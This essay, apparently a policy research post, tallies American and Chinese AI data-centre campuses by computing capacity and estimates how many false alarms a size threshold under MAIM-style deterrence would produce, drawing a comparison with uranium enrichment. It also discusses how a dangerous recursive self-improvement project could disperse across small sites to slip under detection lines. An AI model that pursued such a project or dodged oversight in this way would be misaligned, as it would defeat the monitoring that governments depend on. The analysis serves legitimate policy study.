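Companies owned the chips at all 26 sites above 100,000 H100e in mid-2026. Google had eight sites, Meta five, Microsoft four and Amazon three. SpaceXAI and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had two each, and Oracle and Fluidstack, another chip-rental company, had one each. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

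Many of these companies rent computing capacity to others. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs, and that OpenAI's main suppliers have been Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic's have been Amazon and Google. This is good evidence that the owners build to make money, but it does not show what their customers do with the chips.

The tenants' revenue is more informative. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and had reportedly approached $45 billion by May. Its spending on computing rose at a similar pace, from about $3 billion in the first quarter to a reported $6 billion in the second and, according to Epoch AI, nearly $10 billion in the third. In the spring, customers were paying Anthropic enough to cover its computing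 bill. Epoch AI's revenue data for OpenAI was older. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

Other firms' data centres also run these companies' models. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that including this work would raise OpenAI's total computing capacity by around 25 per cent, and Anthropic's by about the same.

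Contracts and prices are further signs of demand. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google, to be delivered over several years, and added CoreWeave as a supplier. OpenAI has signed with Amazon and Google as well as its older partners. Even Meta, which owns about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, rents more from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. By May the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30 per cent, which would be unlikely if the new campuses were standing empty.

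Colossus 1 shows how quickly a site's use can change. xAI had been using the site for its own work, but in 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2025. A foreign government that had classified Colossus 1 by xAI's plans would have had to reclassify it, although its size had not changed. The deal also suggests that xAI preferred the rent to keeping the chips for its own research, which is hard to reconcile with an all-out race for dominance.

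Capital spending is large, but it is weaker evidence because it reflects what investors expect rather than what customers have bought. Epoch AI expected worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. It put US investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4 per cent of GDP in the first quarter, twice the earlier share.

This spending also strains the companies' finances. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. They would then have to draw on savings, borrow or raise money from investors. In August, however, Epoch AI's study of Anthropic's finances found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. If demand disappoints, some campuses may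 stop short of their planned size and others may stand partly empty. An unprofitable campus is more likely to be a bad investment than a secret project, though a rival could wonder why a company keeps building without enough customers.

The more serious counter-evidence concerns who uses the largest sites. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing capacity (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) used less than half of the world total at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, cloud customers and other uses, such as choosing what people see on Instagram. Epoch AI warns that these estimates are more tentative than its usual data, but they suggest that most AI computing is unrelated to the most advanced models.

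That average does not apply to the largest campuses, and the sites above a line become less representative of ordinary cloud computing as the line rises. In the June table, all seven American sites above 300,000 H100e had a link to one of these five developers. The table listed at least one of the developers, or its parent company, as a user of six sites, and Google DeepMind as the owner of the seventh, a Google campus at Pryor, Oklahoma.

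The leading developers' share of the total may also grow. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. If their capacity quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. OpenAI alone expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. If that means 12 GW, it would equal nearly 60 per cent of the combined facility power of the 99 sites in the database today.

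Some of these developers say they are aiming for superintelligence. Meta named its main AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, promised the division "industry-leading levels of compute". Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta split its AI computing about equally between advanced AI and systems that recommend posts and advertisements. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that the balance has since shifted significantly towards advanced AI. Meta's Prometheus and Hyperion campuses are for its own use, so no outside tenant's business could explain them.

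Not all the demand comes from paying customers, either. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of AI coding agents, valued at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month in the autumn of 2026. This does not show that any campus exists mainly for research, but it does mean that a company's customers and researchers can compete for the same chips.

There is strong evidence that American companies are building these campuses to make money. There is much weaker evidence that the largest campuses are not developing the most advanced AI, because developing such AI is also OpenAI's and Anthropic's business. A rival that accepted every revenue figure could still worry about what those companies will build next.

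### Stargate UAE

A count of sites on American soil leaves out Stargate UAE, a campus in the United Arab Emirates that could soon be among the world's largest. The Emirati company G42 owns it, and OpenAI is to use it. In its June table, Epoch AI projected that Stargate UAE would have 250,000 H100e in December 2026 and 2.0 million at the start of 2028. The 2028 figure would put it level with Goodnight, a Google campus in Texas, and well ahead of Colossus 2's present capacity.

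If China drew its line at one million H100e and counted campuses abroad with American users as well as those on American territory, Stargate UAE would raise the projected count for 2028 from seven to eight. To act against that eighth campus, China would have to threaten an Emirati company's property. If China excluded the site, an American developer could have two million H100e abroad without crossing the line.

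Lower lines would also catch other foreign sites with American owners or users. Google's data centre at Waltham Cross, near London, has had about 124,000 H100e since September 2025, according to Globaia. A campus at Sines, in Portugal, should have 470,000 by late 2027, with Microsoft as its user. American sites can have foreign users too. Epoch AI lists G42 alongside Anthropic as a user of Lake Mariner in New York State, already one of the 26 American sites above 100,000 H100e.

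## Counting the Chinese campuses above each line

The largest Chinese campus with a published estimate has 221 MW of IT power, less than a fifth of Colossus 2's. Companies in China plan several sites of a gigawatt or more, and news reports do not always distinguish planned sites from operating ones.

### Campuses already running

Epoch AI's 2026 estimates cover at least four running campuses of over 150 MW:

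| Campus | Chip owner | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin, Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | ByteDance (a guess) | 221 MW | 123,000 |
| Wuhu, Anhui | Huawei | 197 MW | 53,000 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| Zhangbei, Hebei | Alibaba | 169 MW | 32,000 |

Together they have 757 MW, less than Abilene alone, and about 289,000 H100e, a fifth of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

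VNET, which builds data centres and rents them out, has described its Ulanqab campus as a site for large language models that handles training work. Epoch AI estimates that the first four buildings opened between July and December 2025. It projects that the campus will reach 700 MW and 388,000 H100e in September 2027, although it notes that the nine buildings involved may not all be running until early 2028. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026) that VNET's first phase in the city has operated since October 2024. But none of the campus buildings had a finished roof in Epoch AI's satellite images from February 2025, so Xinhua may be referring to a different VNET building.

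In a headline, Epoch AI puts Horinger at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Horinger's present 81,000 H100e is only 5.5 per cent. The headline figure fits the 104,000 H100e that Epoch AI expects from late December 2026, when a fourth building should open. That date allows three months to install the servers after a local government notice in September that the building was complete. Epoch AI expects 351 MW and 141,000 H100e at Horinger in early 2028, and mentions an unconfirmed report of a second phase that could bring the campus to 50 buildings. It projects no growth at Zhangbei.

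### Plans and first phases

Bloomberg reported in July 2026, citing unnamed people familiar with the project, that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek plans to add about 1 GW in Ulanqab. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026), a Chinese account of that report, DeepSeek intends to build some of the capacity and lease the rest from other companies, with at least part of the total running by the end of 2027 or early 2028. If DeepSeek spreads the capacity across its own buildings and those of several landlords, it may never have a single campus above a one-gigawatt line.

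DeepSeek has not confirmed the project, but its job advertisements support the story. In April, CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026) described several senior openings in Ulanqab, and a later advertisement mentioned building a gigawatt-scale campus. DeepSeek may already have been renting computers in the city. *当乌兰察布遇见DeepSeek* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that the city's big-data bureau lists DeepSeek alongside Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu as companies with model-training projects there. Bloomberg later reported that DeepSeek was preparing a large order of Huawei chips, but according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, nobody has disclosed its size or whether DeepSeek has signed a contract.

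Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, is reportedly already running part of a 1 GW data centre on Chinese chips. Z.ai has not disclosed the location, capacity or chip supplier, according to *DeepSeek Plans 1GW Data Center in Inner Mongolia, China* (Oladimeji, 2026). A foreign government therefore could not locate or measure this campus from public sources.

The renewable-energy company Envision opened its Galaxy Campus in Ulanqab in August 2026. Envision (2026) announced a design that could grow to over 2 GW and hold up to a million AI chips. The first phase is 120 MW, according to Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)*. The research firm SemiAnalysis visited in September and found four phases totalling 800 MW for two unnamed internet companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*.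 The 800 MW figure is better for a count because it comes from outsiders who saw the site and covers capacity that has customers. It would also leave the campus below one gigawatt.

Envision's computing target of a million petaflops is just as hard to place above or below a line. A petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second. If Envision counts 8-bit calculations, as Epoch AI does, the target equals about 500,000 H100e. If it counts 16-bit calculations, which an H100 performs half as fast, the target equals about a million H100e.

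VNET and GDS, another company that rents out data centres, also have gigawatt programmes. BTW Media reports that GDS is building a gigawatt-scale cluster in Ulanqab, and that its AI orders now average more than 50 MW, with some reaching 100 MW. Filling a gigawatt would take 10 to 20 orders of that size, so the cluster could house many unrelated customers. VNET told investors that it aims to have 10 GW under management by 2036, though that total covers the whole company. Epoch AI says the programme includes three gigawatt-class clusters.

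These companies also take time to fill the data centres they build. *GDS Q3 2026* (Sean, 2026) reports that GDS's halls take 12 months to fill and that VNET has 330 MW of capacity not yet in use, more than the IT power of its Ulanqab campus.

### A city that uses a gigawatt

Ulanqab shows how much depends on where a government draws the boundary of a site. According to the local statistics bureau, as Caixin Global reports, internet data services in the city used 4 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity in the first half of 2026, up 85 per cent on a year earlier. Dividing by the hours in those 181 days gives the average draw:

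4,000,000,000 kWh ÷ (181 × 24 hours) ≈ 921,000 kW, or about 0.92 GW

Xinhua's annual figures are consistent with this. The agency reports that the city's data centres used 4.3 billion kWh in 2025, an average of 0.49 GW, and will use an estimated 9 billion kWh in 2026, an average of 1.03 GW. To reach 9 billion, they would have to average 1.13 GW in the second half of the year, so together they probably now draw more than a gigawatt.

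No single campus comes close. If overhead was 20 to 40 per cent and the average draw was 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, VNET's campus would have used between 160 and 250 MW in the first half of the year, roughly a sixth to a quarter of the city's total. The rest belongs to many owners. By the end of 2025 the city had attracted 84 data-centre projects, and companies with computing infrastructure there include Alibaba, Huawei and Apple. If the United States treated Ulanqab as one site, it would be threatening an area that contains an American company's data centre.

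Alibaba may be a harder case. Caixin Global reports that its cloud division operates nearly half of the city's data centres. If they also use nearly half of the electricity, together they draw about 0.45 GW on average, roughly twice as much as VNET's campus. Under Epoch AI's 10-kilometre rule of thumb, those close together would count as a single campus, which could then be the largest in China but would still be below a gigawatt.

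Shared power supplies make it even harder to tell where one campus ends and another begins. Xinhua describes an industrial park in Ulanqab's high-tech zone where 22 computing projects are under construction. The government is to develop wind and solar power for the whole park, which will distribute the electricity to the individual data centres. An analyst tracing power lines could mistake competing companies for one very large customer.

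### Why companies build there

Cheap electricity is Inner Mongolia's main commercial attraction for data centres. In *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub*, Chen quotes a price of 0.32 to 0.35 yuan per kWh, about 5 US cents, and an Alibaba Cloud manager who called it the most decisive factor. 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) puts prices in eastern China generally above 0.6 yuan. A data centre that draws a full gigawatt all year would save about 2.2 billion yuan ($325 million) from a gap of 0.25 yuan. Caixin Global gives a saving of 5 billion yuan, which would require a much wider gap. Even the smaller saving is a good reason for a company with no military purpose to build in Inner Mongolia.

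Ulanqab's cool climate reduces the cost of cooling, and Beijing is 350 kilometres away. A signal takes about 4 milliseconds to get there and back, so data centres in Ulanqab can serve customers in the capital as well as train models.

Demand has grown fast too. The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects* cites official figures that put China's daily use of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, at 140 trillion in March 2026, about 1,400 times the level of early 2024. Alibaba's first halls in Ulanqab, which opened in 2020, ran out of capacity after demand jumped in late 2023. GDS's customers sign contracts for 8 to 15 years, which suggests they expect the demand to last.

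### The state's part

The Chinese government is steering much of this construction. Its East Data, West Computing programme, launched in 2021, moves computing from crowded eastern cities to regions with spare land and renewable power. The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities*, a Bloomberg story based on research by BloombergNEF, lists Inner Mongolia among eight national computing hubs. Hub status brings investment and targets for efficiency, clean power and capacity use. Work that can tolerate a delay, such as storage or training, is supposed to go west, while services like autonomous driving stay near their users.

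Large projects also need national approval before construction begins. BloombergNEF presents this as an attempt to prevent speculative or duplicate building, because official enthusiasm has already led to overcapacity in other Chinese industries.

Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026) describes a vice premier's visit in May to data centres in Beijing, Hebei and Inner Mongolia. Ding was inspecting progress on a state-led national computing network, and he called for self-reliance in chips and software. Inner Mongolia plans to invest 731 billion yuan in computing, but projects already in operation account for only 7.46 per cent of that, or about 55 billion yuan. Trivium China doubts that the plan assumes access to Nvidia chips. Without them, the plan would depend on how fast Chinese chip production can grow.

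Local governments are involved as well. Western Inner Mongolia has its own grid, separate from the national company that supplies most of China. Huxiu argues that this lets officials arrange direct supplies from wind and solar farms, saving a one-gigawatt project nearly 500 million yuan a year. In the Zhangjiakou area, which includes Zhangbei, the data-centre company Chindata signed a ten-year agreement with the city's investment corporation. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* observes that the location makes sense for both private business and the national strategy.

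A single site can have a private owner, electricity from a public project, national approval and a place in a government plan. This mixture makes it harder for outsiders to establish that a campus is ordinary business, since none of these facts reveals much about the work inside. Every large project needs approval, whether it stores videos or trains models, so approval is not evidence of a secret programme. Private ownership does not rule out such a programme, because a government with this much influence over sites and electricity could ask a company for computing time without building anything new.

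Official publicity adds to the ambiguity. *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026), in the state-owned Global Times, presented Envision's and DeepSeek's projects as proof of China's institutional advantages in AI. The newspaper also reported that Envision's park was complete, although its first phase was 6 per cent of the planned 2 GW. A reader in Washington could take this as evidence of a national project much larger than what has been built.

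### Chinese computing in Malaysia and elsewhere

Chinese companies also use a great deal of computing capacity abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that they can access about 1.03 million H100e remotely, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The middle figure is more than three times the capacity of the four campuses in China listed above. Most of the remote capacity comes from projects in South-East Asia, and the largest source of uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and the American company Oracle. Tencent and Alibaba also have projects in the region.

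ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use this capacity for large training runs, because of the delay in communicating over such distances. The delay would be a problem if one run had to be split between China and Malaysia, but it should matter much less if the whole run is done in Malaysia. Semafor has reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in the region. Chinese rules on sending user data abroad may be a greater obstacle.

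If the United States extended its threshold to Chinese users abroad, it could threaten a cluster that an American company helped set up.

### How little outsiders can see

ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A separate estimate, based on how much computing Chinese models need, came to roughly the same number. ChinaTalk still says it is confident only to within an order of magnitude, mainly because nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought in or how much capacity Chinese companies rent abroad.

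About 1.8 million of the total is inside China. The four running campuses in the table have 16 per cent of that, while Epoch AI's database as a whole covered an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in September 2026.

Figures for the same place can also conflict. In August, Ulanqab reported 172,000 petaflops of operating capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the VNET campus alone has the equivalent of 243,000 petaflops in 8-bit calculations, more than the city's total. If the city counts in 16-bit calculations, the campus would have about 122,000 petaflops, or 71 per cent of the total. That is hard to reconcile with its much smaller share of the electricity, or with Alibaba running nearly half of the data centres. Either one of the estimates is wrong or they cover different things.

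Campus sizes can also be estimated from figures published for other purposes. According to a promotional release from Hohhot, the regional capital, China Mobile's computing centre there paid about 290 million yuan for electricity in 2025. At the local price of 0.36 yuan per kWh, that is an average of 92 MW, which suggests another campus with a capacity of over 100 MW. Forecasts also differ widely. BloombergNEF expects China's data centres to use 329 billion kWh in 2030, whereas Caixin Global cites a possible 700 billion.

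### The two countries at each line

The Chinese columns in the table below count only the four campuses with estimates and leave out the plans. The American figures come from the earlier tally and its later additions. The American figures for 2026 are from the end of June for the first three lines and from late November for the other two.

| Line | US sites, 2026 | Chinese sites, late 2026 | US sites, January 2028 | Chinese sites, January 2028 |
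|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | at least 32 | 1 | at least 49 | 2 |
| 300,000 H100e | 7 | 0 | 21 | 1 |
| 500,000 H100e | 5 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 H100e | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 1 GW of IT power | 2 | 0 | at least 2 | 0 |

Any line low enough to include even one of these Chinese campuses today also includes dozens of American ones. Of the four Chinese campuses, only VNET's is above 100,000 H100e, though Horinger is due to pass that level within weeks. To include all four, a government would have to lower the line to about 30,000 H100e, which would raise the American count well above 32.

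The Chinese count at 100,000 H100e is probably too low, but ChinaTalk's figures can be used to estimate a maximum. If every AI chip in China sat in a campus of exactly that size, there would be 18 such campuses. Using the top of ChinaTalk's range for every source of chips raises the maximum to 30, still below the American count. Chips delivered since that estimate would raise it further, but companies actually spread chips over many smaller sites.

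The counts of zero above the highest lines are more reliable. A campus with a million H100e would need more than half of all the AI chips that ChinaTalk places in China. A gigawatt campus would also be hard to overlook, and Bloomberg reported in July that no Chinese company was running anything near that size. Electricity figures for Ulanqab rule out a gigawatt campus there in the first half of 2026, unless it included nearly all of the city's data centres.

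By Epoch AI's dates, China is also falling further behind. VNET's campus passed 100,000 H100e in December 2025, 15 months after Colossus 1 did. It should pass 300,000 by about September 2027, about 27 months after New Carlisle did.

A one-gigawatt line therefore applies only to American campuses until the planned Chinese ones are built. DeepSeek's project might change that, but its target for late 2027 or early 2028 covers only part of the capacity, and some of that part may be in rented halls. Chinese campuses also generally have less efficient chips, so a gigawatt of IT power with VNET's mix of chips would provide only about 560,000 H100e. With that mix, DeepSeek could cross a one-gigawatt line and still be far below a line set at one million H100e.

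## Estimating how many alarms would be false

Whether an alarm is false depends on what the threatening state wants to prevent. If it wants to prevent an intelligence recursion, a campus of a million H100e used to answer customers' questions is a false positive. If it wants to prevent any capacity to build superintelligence, as with MIRI's earlier line, the same campus is a true positive, because its chips could help train a leading model.

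The choice between these two standards can affect the number of false alarms more than any measurement. All seven American campuses above 300,000 H100e in mid-2026 had a link to one of the five leading developers, so few alarms about them would have been false by the capacity standard. By the recursion standard, probably all seven alarms would have been false, as far as outsiders can tell. The answer can also change over time under the recursion standard. If a campus serves customers in May and its owner starts fully automated research there in October, an alarm in May could count as either false or early.

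### One site, several uses

The two standards are harder to apply because, in 2026, companies can serve customers and do research at the same site, and can change how they use it without any new construction.

Colossus 1 opened in September 2024 as a training cluster, and Fortune (2024) reported that xAI had built it to train a model called Grok-3. By the spring of 2026 xAI had moved its training to Colossus 2, according to a post by Elon Musk that Willison, a software developer, quotes on his blog. Anthropic then rented Colossus 1, expecting to have its more than 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month and to use them for subscribers to its Claude models.

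Switching in the other direction can be harder. The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had planned to train its most advanced models across three sites. The links between Colossus 1 and the other two, more than 10 miles away, were too slow. Colossus 1 also had both old and new chips, and in a training run the fast chips often have to wait for the slow ones. SpaceX concluded that the site was worth more rented out.

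A site that is poor for training a leading model might still be good enough for a recursion. Thousands of AI systems doing research would spend much of their time writing code and analysing results, which requires the same kind of computation as serving customers. Many of their experiments could also be much smaller than a full training run.

Software makes it easier to move work between chips and cloud companies. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing describes a "proprietary orchestration layer" that decides which jobs run on which chips across several cloud companies. The prospectus also says that Anthropic needs computing capacity to develop, train, improve and deploy its models. This suggests that a campus's work in a given week can depend on a scheduling decision that outsiders cannot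 see, although it does not prove that every chip can do every job. Revenue does not show how computing is divided between customers' work and research either. Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about two dollars for every dollar it spent on computing, and many different divisions could produce that ratio.

A government also cannot separate companies that have customers from companies that want a recursion, because the same company can be both. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in 2025 that most leading AI companies were planning for a recursion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, the core of Anthropic's business plan, and as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals without it. This is a commentator's interpretation, but a foreign intelligence service could easily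 read the document the same way. To that service, Anthropic would have both a commercial reason for its campuses and a plan to do what MAIM is mainly meant to deter.

### Arnold's two errors

Arnold's essay in AI Frontiers gives an example of each error. In the false positive, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Officials in Washington activate their sabotage plans, and China may retaliate. In the false negative, American spies fail to notice that China has adopted a powerful new model architecture. China reaches superintelligence first, and the United States loses its chance to respond.

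The cloud example is hypothetical but resembles China's programme for a national computing network. An American analyst could see government direction, rapid construction and large orders for chips, all of which would fit either explanation.

Of Arnold's two errors, the false positive comes from reading too much into chips, and the miss comes from an advance that chips would not reveal. A government could therefore adjust its size threshold many times without getting better at noticing a new architecture.

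*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a state that mistakenly believes its rival is training its most advanced system in a particular data centre, and considers firing missiles at the site. The state might make this mistake because the rival has begun to hide its work. If the dangerous project exists but is somewhere else, the state has a false alarm and a miss at once.

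Arnold doubts that either government would distinguish dangerous projects from acceptable use both accurately and in time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a hazard of any race to superintelligence, not of MAIM in particular, though they accept that it could plausibly push states into early or mistaken escalation. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM, but it does not make the alarms more accurate, and whoever sets a threshold still has to estimate how many would be false.

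### The probability that an alarm is true

Three quantities determine how far a government should trust an alarm:

- p is the share of all the campuses under observation that house a dangerous project.
- s is the probability that a dangerous campus crosses the line.
- f is the probability that an ordinary campus crosses it.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

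P(dangerous | flagged) = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

The vertical bar means "given that", and a flagged campus is one that has crossed the line. Nobody has measured p, s or f, so the values below are illustrative. Suppose p is 2 per cent, s is 95 per cent and f is 50 per cent. Out of 1,000 campuses, 20 are dangerous and 980 are ordinary. The line flags 19 of the dangerous ones and 490 of the ordinary ones, so the probability that a flagged campus is dangerous is 19 ÷ 509, or about 4 per cent. The other 96 per cent of alarms are false, even though the line misses only one dangerous campus in 20.

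The table keeps s at 95 per cent and varies the other two inputs:

| Share of campuses that are dangerous (p) | f = 50% | f = 20% | f = 5% | f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 9% | 32% |
| 2% | 4% | 9% | 28% | 66% |
| 10% | 17% | 35% | 68% | 91% |
| 30% | 45% | 67% | 89% | 98% |

Reducing f helps much more than increasing s. In the first example, catching every dangerous project would hardly change the 4 per cent, but flagging only 1 per cent of ordinary campuses would raise it to 66 per cent. This is because an alarm multiplies the odds of danger by s/f, which is only 1.9 in the first example, so the odds do not quite double.

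The result also depends heavily on how danger is defined. By the capacity standard, p might be 90 per cent among the largest campuses rather than 2 per cent. With s and f as in the first example, about 94 per cent of the alarms would then be true. Two governments that define danger differently could therefore apply the same threshold to the same campuses and disagree about whether nearly every alarm was false.

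A government that has a list of flagged campuses can estimate the average probability that each is dangerous without using s and f, by dividing the number of dangerous projects it expects on the list by the number of campuses. Seven American campuses are projected to have more than a million H100e by January 2028. If Beijing thought there was a 10 per cent chance that exactly one of them would house a recursion, the average probability for each would be 1.4 per cent. Even if Beijing were certain that exactly one would, six of the seven alarms would be false.

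### Raising the line

A higher line flags fewer ordinary campuses but also misses more dangerous ones. The next table again imagines 1,000 campuses, 20 of them dangerous, with illustrative values for s and f at three heights:

| Line | s | f | Dangerous campuses flagged | Dangerous campuses missed | False alarms | Probability that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 50% | 19 | 1 | 490 | 4% |
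| Middle | 70% | 10% | 14 | 6 | 98 | 12.5% |
| High | 40% | 1% | 8 | 12 | 10 | 45% |

Moving from the low line to the high one removes 480 false alarms but adds 11 misses. More than half of the alarms at the high line are still false.

The present imbalance between the two countries gives an extreme case. If Washington set its threshold at a million H100e, known Chinese campuses would cause no false alarms, but Washington would also miss a dangerous project at any of them.

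Lowering the threshold reduces misses only up to a point, because some dangerous projects may be too small or too dispersed for any practical threshold to catch. If a fifth of dangerous projects were like this, s could not exceed 80 per cent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect this problem to grow. They argue that better algorithms, chips and methods for training across several sites will eventually let developers advance beyond the current frontier without big data centres.

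Arnold points to R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek developed it with much less money and infrastructure than leading American models required, and officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. R1 is good evidence that a small site can produce a strong model, but weaker evidence that one could produce a decisive lead, since R1 only roughly matched existing American models. DeepSeek itself now reportedly plans to add about a gigawatt of capacity.

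Dispersal also has drawbacks, as SpaceX found when it tried to link Colossus 1 to its other sites, so a company that wants the best model quickly may prefer one large campus. But announcing a threshold would give the builders of a dangerous project a strong reason to disperse anyway, while an ordinary cloud company may have less reason to redesign its sites. The announcement could therefore lower s more than f, and an estimate of s based on how companies build today would be too high.

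### When acting on an alarm pays

A 4 per cent chance of danger may sound too low to justify an attack. Whether it is depends on how much worse a miss would be than a false alarm. Let C(false) be the cost of acting against an ordinary campus, and C(miss) the cost of leaving a dangerous one alone. If P is the probability that the flagged campus is dangerous, acting has an expected cost of (1 − P) × C(false), and waiting has an expected cost of P × C(miss). Acting is cheaper when

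P > C(false) / (C(false) + C(miss))

If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the state should act only when P is above 50 per cent. If a miss is 20 times worse, the threshold falls to 1/21, or about 5 per cent. Leaders who believe that a miss would mean permanent domination by a rival could easily choose a ratio that high, so they may act on a weak signal.

Under these assumptions, the first example, at 3.7 per cent, falls just short of the 4.8 per cent threshold. But if the government believed that 2.6 per cent of campuses were dangerous rather than 2 per cent, the rule would favour acting. No intelligence agency could tell 2 per cent from 2.6 per cent, so the decision would depend on a guess.

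The same costs can help a government decide how high to set the line. Count each false alarm as one unit of cost and each miss as 20, and suppose that the state acts on every alarm:

| Policy | Total cost if a miss is 20 times worse | Total cost if a miss is 100 times worse |
|---|---|---|
| Low line | 510 | 590 |
| Middle line | 218 | 698 |
| High line | 250 | 1,210 |
| Never act | 400 | 2,000 |

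With a ratio of 20, the middle line is best, and the low line is worse than never acting at all. With a ratio of 100, the low line is the best of the four, although it means acting against 490 ordinary campuses to stop 19 dangerous projects. Greater fear of a miss therefore favours a lower line, which covers more ordinary campuses.

At very high ratios the rule produces absurd advice. Once a miss is more than 49 times worse than a false alarm, a 2 per cent share of dangerous campuses is enough to favour acting against a campus picked at random, without any alarm. The rule goes wrong here partly because it assumes that an attack always works. MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project rather than stop it. If an attack succeeds with probability q, and a failed attack leaves the full cost of a miss, the threshold becomes

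P > C(false) / (C(false) + q × C(miss))

With a ratio of 20 and an even chance of success, the threshold rises from about 5 to about 9 per cent. The risk of retaliation would raise it further, because the rival may hit back whether or not the target was dangerous.

The harm done by a false alarm also depends on the response. Spying on an ordinary campus does little harm, so a 4 per cent chance of danger can easily justify it. A missile strike on the same campus could start a war. If striking a harmless campus would be as bad as failing to strike a dangerous one, the probability of danger would have to be above 50 per cent to justify a strike. A cluster-size trigger might therefore be accurate enough for the lowest rung of MAIM's escalation ladder but far too inaccurate for the higher ones.

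The simple rule also leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence. Arnold describes a state that suspects its rival is close to a breakthrough and must choose between waiting for clearer information and attacking at once. Waiting is valuable if new evidence is likely to arrive before the project is finished. A state that expects a breakthrough within days gains little from waiting, and may judge retaliation to be less bad than domination.

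### The missing gap between civil and military use

Iran's nuclear programme, which Hendrycks and Khoja use as a parallel, differs from AI in that inspectors have a measurement that separates most civil use of uranium from military use. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Most nuclear power stations use fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, whereas weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 per cent.

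This gap keeps f very low. An ordinary power company has no use for 90 per cent uranium, so a plant that produces it would be alarming even if very few countries wanted a bomb. If one civil plant in 1,000 gave such a reading for an innocent reason, with p at 2 per cent and s at 95 per cent, about 95 per cent of alarms would be true.

Reactor fuel is closer to bomb material than the percentages suggest, because a plant that has enriched uranium to 5 per cent has already done roughly three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90 per cent. Some research reactors and naval vessels also use highly enriched fuel, and Iran has enriched uranium to 60 per cent, far above what power stations need but below weapons grade. Still, a state has to take further physical steps to turn reactor fuel into bomb material, and inspectors with access to the plant can detect them.

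Computing has no comparable gap in size between commercial and threatening facilities. Ordinary power stations don't run on the most highly enriched uranium, but the largest known computing campuses are commercial. Even if a recursion needed ten times the capacity of today's largest campus, commercial campuses would reach that size in about two years at the recent rate of growth.

Chips do not separate ordinary business from a threat either, since Anthropic trains and runs Claude on the same families of hardware. Networks are a somewhat better indicator. A site with slow links or mismatched chips is less suitable for training a leading model, so a fast, uniform network could be a sign that its owner plans to train one. But companies also train models to sell, and a recursion could do much of its work on a poorer network.

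MIRI describes an extremely short distance between acceptable use, such as AI that develops software on its own, and a decisive advantage, such as a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. A uranium plant has to change its product before it can supply a bomb, whereas an AI company might only have to give a different task to a model that already writes its customers' software.

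## Adding evidence that separates ordinary from dangerous use

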